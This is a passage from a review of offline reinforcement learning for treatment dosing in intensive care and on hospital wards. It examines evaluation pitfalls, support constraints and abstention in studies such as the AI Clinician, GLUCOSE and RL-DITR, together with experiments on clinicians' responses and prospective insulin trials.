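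A treatment effect that loses significance when the analyst divides the day differently may still be real, but it is weak grounds for advice. In the insulin simulations, where researchers could check the estimates, evaluating policies on averaged data overstated their returns.

The number of steps can change the apparent support too. A 120-hour course contains 120 hourly decisions but only 30 four-hourly ones. If clinicians agreed with the policy on 95 per cent of decisions at either step length, the share of courses matching it throughout would be 0.2 per cent with hourly steps and 21 per cent with four-hourly steps. In Rhee's registry, correcting a three-step design to two steps left the estimated gain almost unchanged (0.0020 and 0.0024), but the interval became nearly six times narrower with the same number of patients. An analyst who tries several step lengths and reports only one can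 therefore make a policy look better supported and more precisely measured than it is.

### Diagnostics to ask for

Rhee proposes a six-step checklist: FQE, effective sample size, E-value, a corrected reward, an analysis without reinforcement learning, and stability across subgroups. It comes from experience with a single registry, and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere. It also says little about individual recommendations, which matter most for abstention. A reader deciding whether to trust an estimated gain should ask for:

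- **The weights before any cap.** The study should give the effective sample size as a number of patients, because 10 per cent of 200 is only 20 people. The largest weight, the average weight and the share of capped weights belong beside it.
- **Support where the policy disagrees with clinicians.** An overall figure can look healthy because most recommendations match routine care. The useful count is the number of comparable patients who received the treatment that the policy would have changed to.
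- **A check of the behaviour model on rare treatments.** If it predicts a 1 per cent chance for a group of decisions, clinicians should have made that choice in about 1 per cent of them.
- **Two estimators with different weaknesses, on patients kept out of training.** Agreement adds little if both depend on the same few records, but disagreement larger than the claimed gain is a clear reason to distrust it.
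- **Results under other reasonable choices.** These include the reward with and without baseline prognosis, the discount factor and the length of the time step, all chosen before anyone sees the results.
- **The value of the system as the hospital would run it.** If the system abstains, the estimate should include the fallback and the answer rate. An estimate for the answered cases alone leaves out the patients it handed back.

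## Retrospective studies of dosing and life support

Retrospective studies show what conservative methods recommend when the records come from real patients, but they cannot show whether a dosing system saves lives. The recommendations depend heavily on how many comparable records there are. A study of children on life support had about 42 hours of records for each group of similar patients, while a study of diuretics had nearly 3,800 days.

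### The AI Clinician

Many later studies followed the design of the AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and used the same four-hour steps, 25 dose combinations and survival reward as Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis model. Before calculating the best action for each group, they removed actions that clinicians had taken only a few times in that group.

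This exclusion is a simple support rule. It would remove the high dose in the 200-patient example, because that dose has only one record. It protects less against good outcomes that occur by chance in a few patients, such as six survivors out of six.

Komorowski and colleagues trained 500 versions of the system and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower bound. In records from a separate group of hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose clinicians had given the doses the system recommended. But this pattern could appear even if following the system made no difference. Mildly ill patients need little treatment, so clinicians and the system tend to agree on low doses, and most of these patients survive. Severely ill patients receive higher and more varied doses, so disagreement is more likely, and more of them die.

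Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the result in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* They examined the treatments the system would have given individual patients, because a good average can hide bad advice for some of them. Frost and Harris cite this critique among the evidence that regrouping records into fixed time windows can bias an evaluation.

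Festor, Jia and colleagues, including Komorowski, examined the system's safety more directly in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four kinds of hazardous decision in sepsis treatment. In the records they studied, the AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians in three of the four scenarios, with no significant difference in the fourth. They then retrained the system with a reward that discouraged these decisions, which made it safer by the same measures without lowering its estimated performance.

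Clinicians may have had good reasons, not shown in the records, for some of the hazardous decisions. A list of hazards will also miss any untested dose that nobody thought to include.

### Children on life support

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is a form of life support in which a machine pumps blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it. It is rare in children, with only 2,394 paediatric cases recorded by an international registry in 2021. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a minimum count makes it possible to learn from so little data.

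The records covered 78 children, with an average of 80 hours each. Every hour, the policy could raise, lower or leave unchanged each of four controls: the blood flow and oxygen flow through the machine, and the oxygen concentrations in the machine and the ventilator. The reward increased when measurements such as blood pressure and blood oxygen moved towards their target ranges, and it fell when a child developed a neurological injury.

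The researchers sorted the hourly records into 100 groups and applied the SPIBB rule with a minimum count of 5, 10 or 15. They trained on two-thirds of the children at a time and tested on the rest, which leaves an average of

$$\frac{78\times 80\times \tfrac{2}{3}}{100}\approx 42$$

training hours per group. Clinicians usually left the controls alone. If they did so 90 per cent of the time, a typical group would include about four changes to a given control, counting increases and decreases together. Neither direction would then reach even the lowest minimum, and the policy would simply copy the clinicians in that group.

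| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained learner | −0.18 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Minimum count 5 | −3.04 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Minimum count 10 | −3.56 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Minimum count 15 | −3.56 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

With a minimum count of 5, the constrained policy has about 31 per cent of the unconstrained learner's estimated advantage over imitation and about 23 per cent of its additional disagreement with clinicians. Raising the minimum to 10 nearly halves the disagreement, so in this experiment the minimum count controls how far the policy departs from usual care.

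The combined score does not show that the constrained policy is the best compromise. It is the harmonic mean of estimated value and agreement with clinicians, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A policy therefore scores higher for matching clinicians' decisions, whether or not those decisions were right. The rescaling also uses the highest and lowest results among the policies tested, so adding another policy could change every score.

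The advantage over imitation is also uncertain. The constrained policy falls back on how often clinicians took each action in a group, but the imitation policy in the table is a different model of clinicians' behaviour. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues do not report the estimated value of the fallback alone, so some of the 1.28-point gain may come from this difference between the models. With a minimum of 15, for example, the constrained policy's estimated value is 0.76 higher than the imitation policy's, although it disagrees with clinicians only slightly more often.

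The estimates cover only a short part of treatment. The researchers used fitted Q-evaluation, which carries rewards back by one hour in each round. They ran ten rounds, so the value at the start of treatment covers roughly the first ten hours of courses that average 80 hours. An injury on the third day would not affect that value, although the system is meant to prevent such injuries.

Another problem is that the length of each record depends on the child's outcome. The researchers kept only the first 48 hours for children whose neurological scores stayed normal, but kept everything up to the last assessment for those with a persistent or worsening injury. The later hours therefore come mainly from injured children, and a learner could associate settings that are common late in treatment with injury even if those settings are harmless.

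The counts also make the support look stronger than it is, because they are counts of hours rather than children. One child whose blood flow rose in five similar hours could provide all the support for raising it. The researchers also count support for each control separately, although the four controls have 81 possible combinations of changes. The policy could therefore recommend lowering the machine's blood flow and the ventilator's oxygen in the same hour, even if clinicians had often lowered each but never both together.

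The system never abstains. When no action has enough records, it only imitates past practice. A clinician would not know whether a recommendation came from comparing outcomes or from copying what other clinicians did. The system could instead use the same record counts to withhold a recommendation unless at least two actions have enough support to compare. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues say that the system needs testing at other hospitals and direct evaluation by clinicians before any clinical use.

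### Insulin after cardiac surgery

Insulin records are much more plentiful. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, a system that recommends an insulin dose every hour for the first day after surgery. The researchers trained it on 5,228 patients and tested it on 920 others from the same hospital and 649 from a database of many US hospitals.

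GLUCOSE combines CQL with a method that learns the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only the average. The distribution can distinguish between two doses with the same average result when one carries a greater risk of dangerously low glucose. It helps describe how much patients' responses vary, but it does not measure how much data supports each dose. In the 200-patient example, the only patient recorded as receiving the high dose survived, so the learned distribution would show certain survival. GLUCOSE therefore relies on the CQL penalty to discourage rare doses.

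| | Same hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' return | −1.29 | −1.02 |
| GLUCOSE's estimated return | 0.00 | −0.63 |
| Treating clinicians' average distance from endocrinologists' doses | 1.97 units | 2.24 units |
| GLUCOSE's average distance | 0.90 units | 1.90 units |
| Senior intensivists' average distance | 0.82 units | 1.58 units |

The estimated advantage over clinicians is 1.29 at the same hospital but 0.39 at other hospitals. One likely reason is that Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and chose the best one by its results on the same 920 patients used for the first estimate. The result from other hospitals is more trustworthy, although the researchers had to exclude 4,838 patients with unclear medication records, leaving only about 12 per cent of that group.

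The comparison also uses model-predicted returns for GLUCOSE but observed returns for clinicians. If fitted Q-evaluation overestimates returns in these data, the error makes GLUCOSE look better relative to the clinicians. Applying the same estimator to the clinicians' decisions would have tested for this overestimation.

Much of the apparent gain may also come from the choice of target. Desman and colleagues define good control as 70 to 180 mg/dL, but the reward is highest between 140 and 180. A reading of 100 scores −0.49, worse than the −0.40 for a reading of 200. The largest disagreements occurred at around 140 mg/dL, where clinicians at the first hospital averaged 5.9 units an hour and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. Guidelines for critically ill patients support the higher range, so the smaller dose may be sensible. But clinicians who aimed for a lower level would score badly even if they reached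 it.

Glucose stayed in range most often when clinicians gave the doses that GLUCOSE recommended. As with the AI Clinician, this could be because stable patients are easier to treat.

For 20 patients, two endocrinologists reviewed the full record, including the glucose readings that followed each decision, and recorded the doses they would have given. GLUCOSE's doses were closer to theirs than the treating clinicians' doses were, although it used only the information available at each hour. At the other hospitals the difference was small, about a third of a unit. The tests compared hourly doses from only ten patients in each database, and doses for the same patient are not independent, so the p-values are probably too low.

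Two other intensivists then rated the dosing plans without knowing who or what had produced them. They rated GLUCOSE's plans at least as highly as those of senior colleagues for safety, effectiveness and acceptability. This suggests that experts found the doses reasonable, which is useful to know before a trial, but no patient received them.

GLUCOSE cannot recommend more than 10 units of insulin an hour. Only 2.29 per cent of recorded doses were higher, and Desman and colleagues want a physician to decide when a patient may need more. However, they also capped the recorded doses at 10 units an hour. If a patient received 15 units an hour and glucose dropped sharply, the training data show the drop after a dose of 10, which makes that dose look stronger than it is. Frost and Harris removed the largest rate changes, which loses information about high doses but does not mislabel them.

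Frost and Harris also address timing. Desman and colleagues divided the day into hours, whereas Insulin4RL treats every glucose measurement as a decision, whenever it was taken. If the infusion rate stayed the same from five minutes before the measurement to 30 minutes after it, the data set records a decision to maintain the rate. Hospital records list changes but rarely decisions to leave the rate unchanged, so the apparent support for an unchanged dose depends on a labelling rule like this one.

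Irregular timing also affects how a learner weights future rewards. A fixed discount factor of 0.95 per decision gives the next reading the same weight whether it comes after ten minutes or six hours. Frost and Harris compared this with a factor of 0.999 per minute, which gives a weight of 0.99 after ten minutes and 0.70 after six hours. They trained CQL and IQL both ways on the same patients, inputs and recorded decisions, and the estimated returns differed. IQL with time-based discounting did best.

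All the learned policies appeared to improve on the clinicians. Frost and Harris also applied fitted Q-evaluation to the clinicians' own decisions, and the estimates closely matched the recorded returns. This check is useful but does not cover doses that clinicians rarely gave. They offer the data set as a benchmark, and their experiments do not include an unprotected learner or an abstention rule.

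### When poor decisions dominate the records

A conservative method assumes that common actions are safer to recommend, so it tends to repeat mistakes that clinicians often make. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, using data from 1,302,461 clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore.

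At each visit, the doctor could leave treatment unchanged, raise or lower doses, or start one of ten types of drug. The most common action accounted for 64 per cent of visits and the rarest for 0.01 per cent. Doctors left treatment unchanged at 51.2 per cent of visits where the patient's HbA1c, a measure of long-term glucose, was above the target of 7 per cent. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that this may reflect clinical inertia, doctors' failure to step up treatment because they lack time or expertise.

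They tried to make CQL less cautious in two ways, by lowering the penalty setting $\alpha$ and by resampling the training records to remove some examples of common actions and copy examples of rare ones. The table also includes a deep Q-learner with no protection against unsupported actions. The table's last column shows how often each method's recommendations followed a rule against starting sulphonylureas, a type of glucose-lowering drug, in patients over 70.

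| Method | Agreement with doctors | Stepped up treatment when above target | Obeyed the rule for over-70s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 40.3% | 98.1% |
| CQL, $\alpha$ = 1.0 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 98.7% |
| CQL, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 98.4% |
| CQL, strongest resampling | 41.3% | 76.1% | 93.1% |
| Unprotected learner | 1.5% | 97.5% | 93.1% |

At the higher penalty, CQL stepped up treatment slightly less often than the doctors did, so it did not correct any inertia. Lowering the penalty or resampling the records made it step up treatment much more often. But stepping up treatment is not always right, because a patient may have recently started a new drug or may not be taking the drugs already prescribed. The unprotected learner scored highest on this measure but agreed with the doctors on almost nothing, so a high score alone is little evidence of good treatment decisions.

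Resampling changes how often each action appears in the training data but adds no evidence. The strongest version made the rarest action about 776 times as common. If a designer copied the one high-dose record in the 200-patient example until each action made up a third of the data, CQL's penalty for all three actions would be zero, and the system would recommend the high dose however large $\alpha$ was. A designer who resamples should therefore count support in the original records.

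The strongest resampling also led the system to break the safety rule for over-70s more often, in 6.9 per cent of cases compared with 1.3 per cent for CQL at the higher penalty. Nambiar and colleagues corrected this by limiting the final choice to actions that the guidelines allow. With that limit, the resampled version still stepped up treatment at 68.5 per cent of visits where the patient was above target.

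By weighted importance sampling, the doctors' policy scored −6.7, CQL with the higher penalty 3.7 and the resampled version 5.7. These figures are hard to trust because probably few patients received the recommended treatment at every visit. Patients had 18 visits on average. If every patient had exactly 18, and CQL agreed with the doctor 62.5 per cent of the time, independently at each visit, only about three of the 14,000 or so test patients would have received the recommended treatment throughout. The actual number would be higher, because some patients had fewer visits and agreement would cluster. But the resampled version agreed with doctors less often, so its higher score has even less evidence behind it.

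Nambiar and colleagues found a similar but milder imbalance in sepsis records. The most common action, the lowest dose range of both fluids and vasopressors, made up 27.1 per cent of decisions. Resampling again led CQL to recommend high doses more often. This could correct undertreatment or harm patients, and it is impossible to tell which from how often each action appears in the records.

GLUCOSE uses a related technique that samples treatment courses with good results more often. This keeps poor decisions from dominating the training data. But courses may have good results because the patients were healthier, in which case the technique oversamples the treatment of healthier patients.

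### Departing from usual care in two states out of 60

A system can also limit the number of situations in which it disagrees with clinicians. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) did this for loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid from the body. The study used 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine by patients who needed extra oxygen. The decision was whether to give the drug each day, not how much.

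The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 60 states and trained the policy with BCQ and a further penalty on actions with uncertain results. They then looked for "unimportant states", in which giving or withholding the drug made little difference to the estimated outcome. In those states, the system leaves the decision to the clinician.

The final policy deferred in 36 of the 60 states, recommended the clinicians' majority choice in 22, and recommended a different choice in only two. Because the states were of similar size, the system would make a recommendation on roughly 40 per cent of days and depart from usual practice on about 3 per cent. Even in the 22 states where it matched the majority, it would change care for patients whom clinicians would have treated differently.

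This makes the policy less disruptive and much easier to evaluate, because most recorded decisions already match it. The training records also contain nearly 3,800 days per state, with two actions to choose between. Lee and colleagues trained on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested on stays from 2019. They estimated that, among patients who passed through either of the two divergent states, the policy would reduce mortality from 3.8 to 2.2 per cent, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 2.7).

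Confounding could still explain the result if doctors gave or withheld diuretics in those two states because of something missing from the records. But the result gives researchers a specific question to investigate, since a clinician can examine two types of patient much more easily than a policy that differs from doctors' decisions in every state.

The deferral rule abstains when the two best actions are close in value, and no rule of this kind detects a lack of records. BCQ and the uncertainty penalty partly compensate during training, but detecting an unfamiliar patient would require a separate check, because the system assigns every patient to one of the 60 states.

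### Choosing among clinician-like proposals

Some systems apply their limits when they give advice. One is R-LLMC, which Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They trained its language model on clinicians' past decisions to assign a probability to each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, based on a patient's measurements.

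At each four-hour step, the system draws eight proposals from these probabilities, often with repeats. A separate model, trained with the same expectile method as IQL, makes two estimates of each proposal's value. The system discards proposals whose two estimates differ too much and picks the remaining proposal with the highest value. If all eight fail this check, the system chooses among all eight anyway, so it always gives a recommendation.

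The limit on how far the system can depart from clinicians comes from the number of proposals. Suppose the actions are ranked from worst to best. Let $F(a)$ be the total probability of action $a$ and every action ranked below it, and let $F^-(a)$ be the same total without $a$. With $N$ proposals, the chance that the system recommends $a$ is

$$F(a)^N-F^-(a)^N.$$

Suppose the language model proposes each option as often as clinicians chose it in the 200-patient example, and the high dose ranks first. Choosing the top-ranked of eight proposals then gives the high dose in $1-0.995^8$, or 3.9 per cent, of cases, although clinicians gave it in only 0.5 per cent. It gives the low dose in 53 per cent and no drug in 43 per cent. Selection can make a rare action at most eight times as likely, but it does not exclude the action. The check for disagreement could also miss the high dose, as other ensembles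 can.

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among clinician-like proposals does not ensure that the logged data support the chosen action. If every proposal fails the check, the system could abstain instead of ignoring the result.

In a test on 500 patients with sepsis, R-LLMC's value under a doubly robust estimator was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the clinicians, a difference of 0.214 (95 per cent interval 0.091 to 0.300). Estimates from fitted Q-evaluation were also higher for R-LLMC, at 0.685 compared with 0.567.

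The gain is large enough to doubt. On a scale where death is −1 and survival is 1, a difference of 0.214 would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, ignoring the small discount for time. Only about 15 per 100 patients in the test group died. Pei and colleagues caution that their values are not changes in mortality.

The doubly robust estimates were also unstable. The estimate for a language model that imitated clinicians, without any selection by value, was −0.108, far below the clinicians' 0.667. This difference of 0.775 is more than three times the gain claimed for R-LLMC, even though the model was trained to copy the clinicians. Fitted Q-evaluation gave the two almost equal estimates, 0.583 and 0.567. Without the check for disagreement, the doubly robust estimate for R-LLMC was 1.022, above the highest possible value of 1.

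Limiting the choice to clinician-like proposals made the policy easier to evaluate. When the system chose among eight proposals, Pei and colleagues had to cap 47 to 48 per cent of the weights for individual decisions, compared with 91.8 per cent when it picked the highest-valued of all 25 actions. But support for the limited policy is still weak, because nearly half of its weights needed a cap.

The researchers also tested the system on data from 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, after retraining every part except the language model and limiting the choice to five vasopressor levels. The estimated gain over clinicians was 0.058, with an interval of −0.043 to 0.172, so there was no clear improvement.

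Selection also helped a simpler numerical model of clinicians' behaviour, so the gain did not depend on using a language model. The language model adds an interface in clinical terms. A separate language model writes an explanation after the system has chosen the treatment, so the explanation cannot influence the choice, and even a convincing explanation is not evidence that the choice was right.

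### Abstention in sedation for burns

A 2026 system for sedating burns patients with propofol and ketamine withheld its recommendation in 7.3 per cent of cases. The study does not establish whether abstaining improved the advice, because its text and results table are inconsistent about which policy scored higher.

Even if that contradiction were resolved, the test would still be weak. A model trained on patient records generates the outcomes, and it is least reliable for the rarely used drug combinations that an abstention rule should withhold. If the model overestimates how well patients do on those combinations, withholding them will appear to make results worse.

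An abstention rate of 7.3 per cent is low enough to be practical, but any threshold can produce a low rate. The number of comparable records for the withheld doses would be more useful. If those doses had about as many records as the recommended ones, the rule would not be detecting poor support.

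## Studies with clinicians and prospective trials

Researchers can use retrospective data to measure how often a policy disagrees with clinicians, but not to see how clinicians would respond to the policy's advice. Clinicians might follow a bad dose recommendation, reject a good one, or take a missing recommendation as a sign that the patient needs no treatment. Researchers have looked for all three responses in experiments with clinicians. In two trials in Shanghai, patients received insulin doses that an AI system recommended.

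### Doctors' doses with and without advice

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed for sepsis patients presented on a computer. Each doctor saw 16 cases, the first four as practice, and chose a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose for the next hour. The screen showed the patient's data, either alone or with one of three additions: the doses clinicians had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those recommended doses with an explanation.

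Doctors who saw the AI Clinician's advice chose doses that differed from those of doctors who saw only the data by an average of 90 millilitres an hour for fluids and 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute for vasopressors. The differences were 85 and 0.05 for doctors who also saw the explanation, and 70 and 0.04 for doctors who saw other clinicians' doses.

These figures exaggerate the effect of the advice. They count increases and decreases alike, and different doctors treated the same patient with and without advice, so some difference would appear even if everyone ignored the advice. The 70 millilitres for other clinicians' doses was not statistically significant (p = 0.87), which suggests that ordinary variation between doctors accounts for much of the 90 millilitres. Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice improved treatment.

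The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of their group. It did not tell the doctor how many similar patients had received the recommended dose. On a scale of 1 to 5, trainees rated the explanation's usefulness at 2.2 and senior doctors at 2.0. These ratings did not predict how closely a doctor followed the advice. Both groups gave higher ratings, 3.0 and 2.4, to the idea of showing the AI's dose beside other clinicians' doses. That would let a doctor see when the system recommends a dose that clinicians rarely gave, but the experiment did not test such a display.

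### Deliberately unsafe doses

Clinicians are the last safeguard if a system recommends a dangerous dose. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Each doctor treated six sepsis patients and prescribed before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote all the recommendations. Four were safe and two were unsafe, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected heart valves and raised blood pressure.

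The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29 per cent of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The study's abstract gives 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations because it includes cases in which the doctor would not stop the dose but wanted a second opinion. In the remaining six unsafe cases, the doctor did neither.

A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe. If only one in 100 were unsafe, and doctors responded in the same way, then among 1,000 recommendations they would reject about eight of the ten unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Doctors who had to reject that many safe recommendations to catch eight unsafe ones might well stop using the system, or stop checking its recommendations.

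Unsafe advice also affected doctors' own prescriptions. Their vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Their fluid doses moved less after unsafe advice than after safe advice, by an average of 40 millilitres an hour compared with 80. The shift as a fraction of the gap between the doctor's first dose and the recommended one did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. An extreme recommendation can therefore move a prescription further simply because it is further from the doctor's first dose. The doctors who moved most tended to ask for a second opinion, which would limit the harm if a senior colleague were available.

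The 19 doctors with eye-tracking data looked more at the AI screen after unsafe advice, but no more at its explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. When the nurse argued for an unsafe recommendation, doctors kept to their decision in 36 of 38 cases. In the other two cases, the doctors, both junior, agreed to let the unsafe dose go ahead.

The unsafe doses in this experiment were easier to recognise than many unsupported doses would be. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors in a pilot test agreed with 93 per cent of the safe and unsafe labels. Doctors can catch many extreme doses, but the high dose in the 200-patient example might look ordinary. A doctor could not tell from the number on the screen that only one similar patient had ever received it, and only the system could check the records.

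### What people do when the system defers

Most calculations of the benefit of abstention assume that people decide as they would without the system. For instance, the value of 0.705 for abstaining in the 200-patient example no longer applies if a deferral message changes clinicians' choices.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, separated the effect of the deferral message from the effect of seeing the withheld prediction. They asked 198 people online whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 photographs on which an AI system would have deferred, chosen so that the system's prediction was right for exactly half. The table shows how often participants were right. The two approximate figures are calculated from the reported averages.

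| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Told that the system deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The deferral message improved accuracy, perhaps because people concentrated harder on a photograph they expected to be difficult. Showing the prediction reduced accuracy. Without a deferral message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The system tended to make mistakes on photographs that people also found difficult, so when its prediction was wrong, participants were often unsure themselves and therefore more likely to follow it.

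If those two effects stayed the same, showing withheld predictions would help only if more than 63 per cent of them were right. A dosing system that abstains because it lacks records cannot estimate what percentage of its withheld doses are right, which is a reason to keep them hidden. However, judging wildlife photographs is very different from treating patients in intensive care, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern in every setting.

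Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, ran a closer test with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They decided whether to give each patient antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. They completed three cases without AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of two AI systems for six more. One system showed predictions for all three causes. The other replaced potentially harmful predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

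The results below cover only the predictions that the second system would withhold.

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatment not given | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| All predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Harmful predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong predictions made clinicians less accurate, and withholding those predictions restored less than half of the lost accuracy. Clinicians went back to giving unneeded treatment about as often as they had originally, but they still failed to give needed treatment about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Failing to treat may be the more harmful error in a condition such as pneumonia, where delay can be deadly.

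Compared with no AI, abstention came with 11 more missed treatments for every 100 that patients needed. Compared with the system that always answered, it left missed treatments unchanged and prevented 14 unneeded treatments per 100. The second comparison is fairer because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to the two systems. In the first, clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in missed treatments. However, Jabbour and colleagues tested each system for statistical significance only against no AI, not against the other system.

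The abstention rule was also far better than any hospital could build, because it used the patients' confirmed diagnoses to find and withhold every wrong prediction. Only about 11 per cent of the withheld predictions were correct. A rule based on counts or densities would miss some bad advice and withhold more good advice.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The predictions that remained on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. That could explain why the results differed from those of the wildlife experiment, in which the system withheld its whole answer, although the participants and the task also differed.

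The same problem could arise with dosing. If a sepsis system recommends a fluid dose but withholds its vasopressor dose, a doctor may assume that the patient needs no vasopressor. A hospital could reduce this risk by withholding both doses, or by stating that the system has data on too few similar patients to advise on vasopressors and that the patient may still need them. These experiments provide no direct evidence for either remedy.

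Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, and by two points among those who had. Experience with such tools may have limited the increase, but the experienced group was also smaller and older and included more physicians, which could explain the difference instead.

### The AI Clinician in hospitals

The AI Clinician's developers planned to introduce it in stages, and Imperial College London's trial registration, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes the first two. In the first study, XP1, the system ran in "shadow mode", producing advice without affecting care. The researchers showed batches of patient data, with names removed, to off-duty intensive-care doctors. The study let them connect the software to live hospital records and check its safety on current British patients, since it had learned from American ones.

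Shadow mode protects patients from bad advice and lets researchers measure how often the system recommends a dose that doctors consider dangerous. Researchers still cannot tell from it whether a busy doctor at the bedside would catch that dose, or what would have happened to the patient.

XP2 addresses the first of these gaps. The plan is to run the system in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units, for patients within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis. Only senior registrars, fellows and consultants would use it. This excludes the most junior doctors, who may need the most protection from bad advice. It also excludes nurses, although Festor and colleagues point out that nurses usually adjust the dose to reach a target set by a doctor, such as a blood pressure.

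The registration gives no results for XP1 and lists XP2 as not yet enrolling. XP2 is planned to include 64 people, doctors and patients combined, to test feasibility before a large randomised trial. Even if all 64 were patients and none came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be nearly 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. XP2 could show that the system works on a ward, but not that it is safe or saves lives.

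### Insulin trials on ordinary wards

Learned insulin dosing has reached patients sooner, in people with type 2 diabetes who are well enough for an ordinary ward. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, developed a system called RL-DITR from the records of 12,981 inpatients. It learns a model of how each patient's glucose responds to insulin and trains a dosing policy inside that model. A term in the training objective pulls the policy's doses towards those that doctors gave. This term is conservative, much like the imitation term in TD3-BC, but it does not account for how many records support a dose.

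The system's doses differed from those of an expert panel by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. The researchers then used the system to treat 16 inpatients for up to five days. The physician in charge reviewed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them. Physicians adopted 90.2 per cent of them.

Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24, and time in the healthy range rose from 61 to 86 per cent. Time below that range stayed at just over 1 per cent. But the trial had no control group, and the patients' glucose would probably have fallen under ordinary care too, because they were in hospital to get it under control, ate standard meals and had their insulin adjusted throughout. None of the 16 patients had severe low glucose, but with so few patients the true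 rate could be as high as 17 per cent.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a system called iNCDSS, with the control group missing from the earlier work. Several of the researchers had worked on RL-DITR, and the two systems may be closely related. However, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describes iNCDSS only as driven by machine learning, so the trial is better evidence for learned insulin dosing in general than for reinforcement learning.

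The trial randomly assigned 149 inpatients at three hospitals to five days of insulin doses from either iNCDSS or senior endocrinologists.

| | iNCDSS | Senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range (70–180 mg/dL) | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time at 54–70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Patients with glucose below 40 mg/dL | 0 of 75 | 0 of 74 |

Time in range was an estimated 2.7 percentage points higher with iNCDSS than with senior physicians, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.7 to 8.0. Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 6 points, so the system met their standard for being no worse than the physicians, but the trial does not show that it is better. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harm, since a true rate of severe low glucose of almost 4 per cent could still produce no cases among 75 people.

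Physicians adopted 752 of the 760 iNCDSS recommendations, so the trial came close to testing the algorithm on its own. They may have rejected only eight because the advice was nearly always good, or because they had stopped looking for errors. In an earlier test of RL-DITR by Wang and colleagues, endocrinologists reviewed its plans twice, at least two weeks apart, and adopted 77.5 per cent the second time, well above the first review. The researchers interpret this as growing trust. Trust is useful if the advice is sound, but it also makes physicians less likely to catch a rare bad dose.

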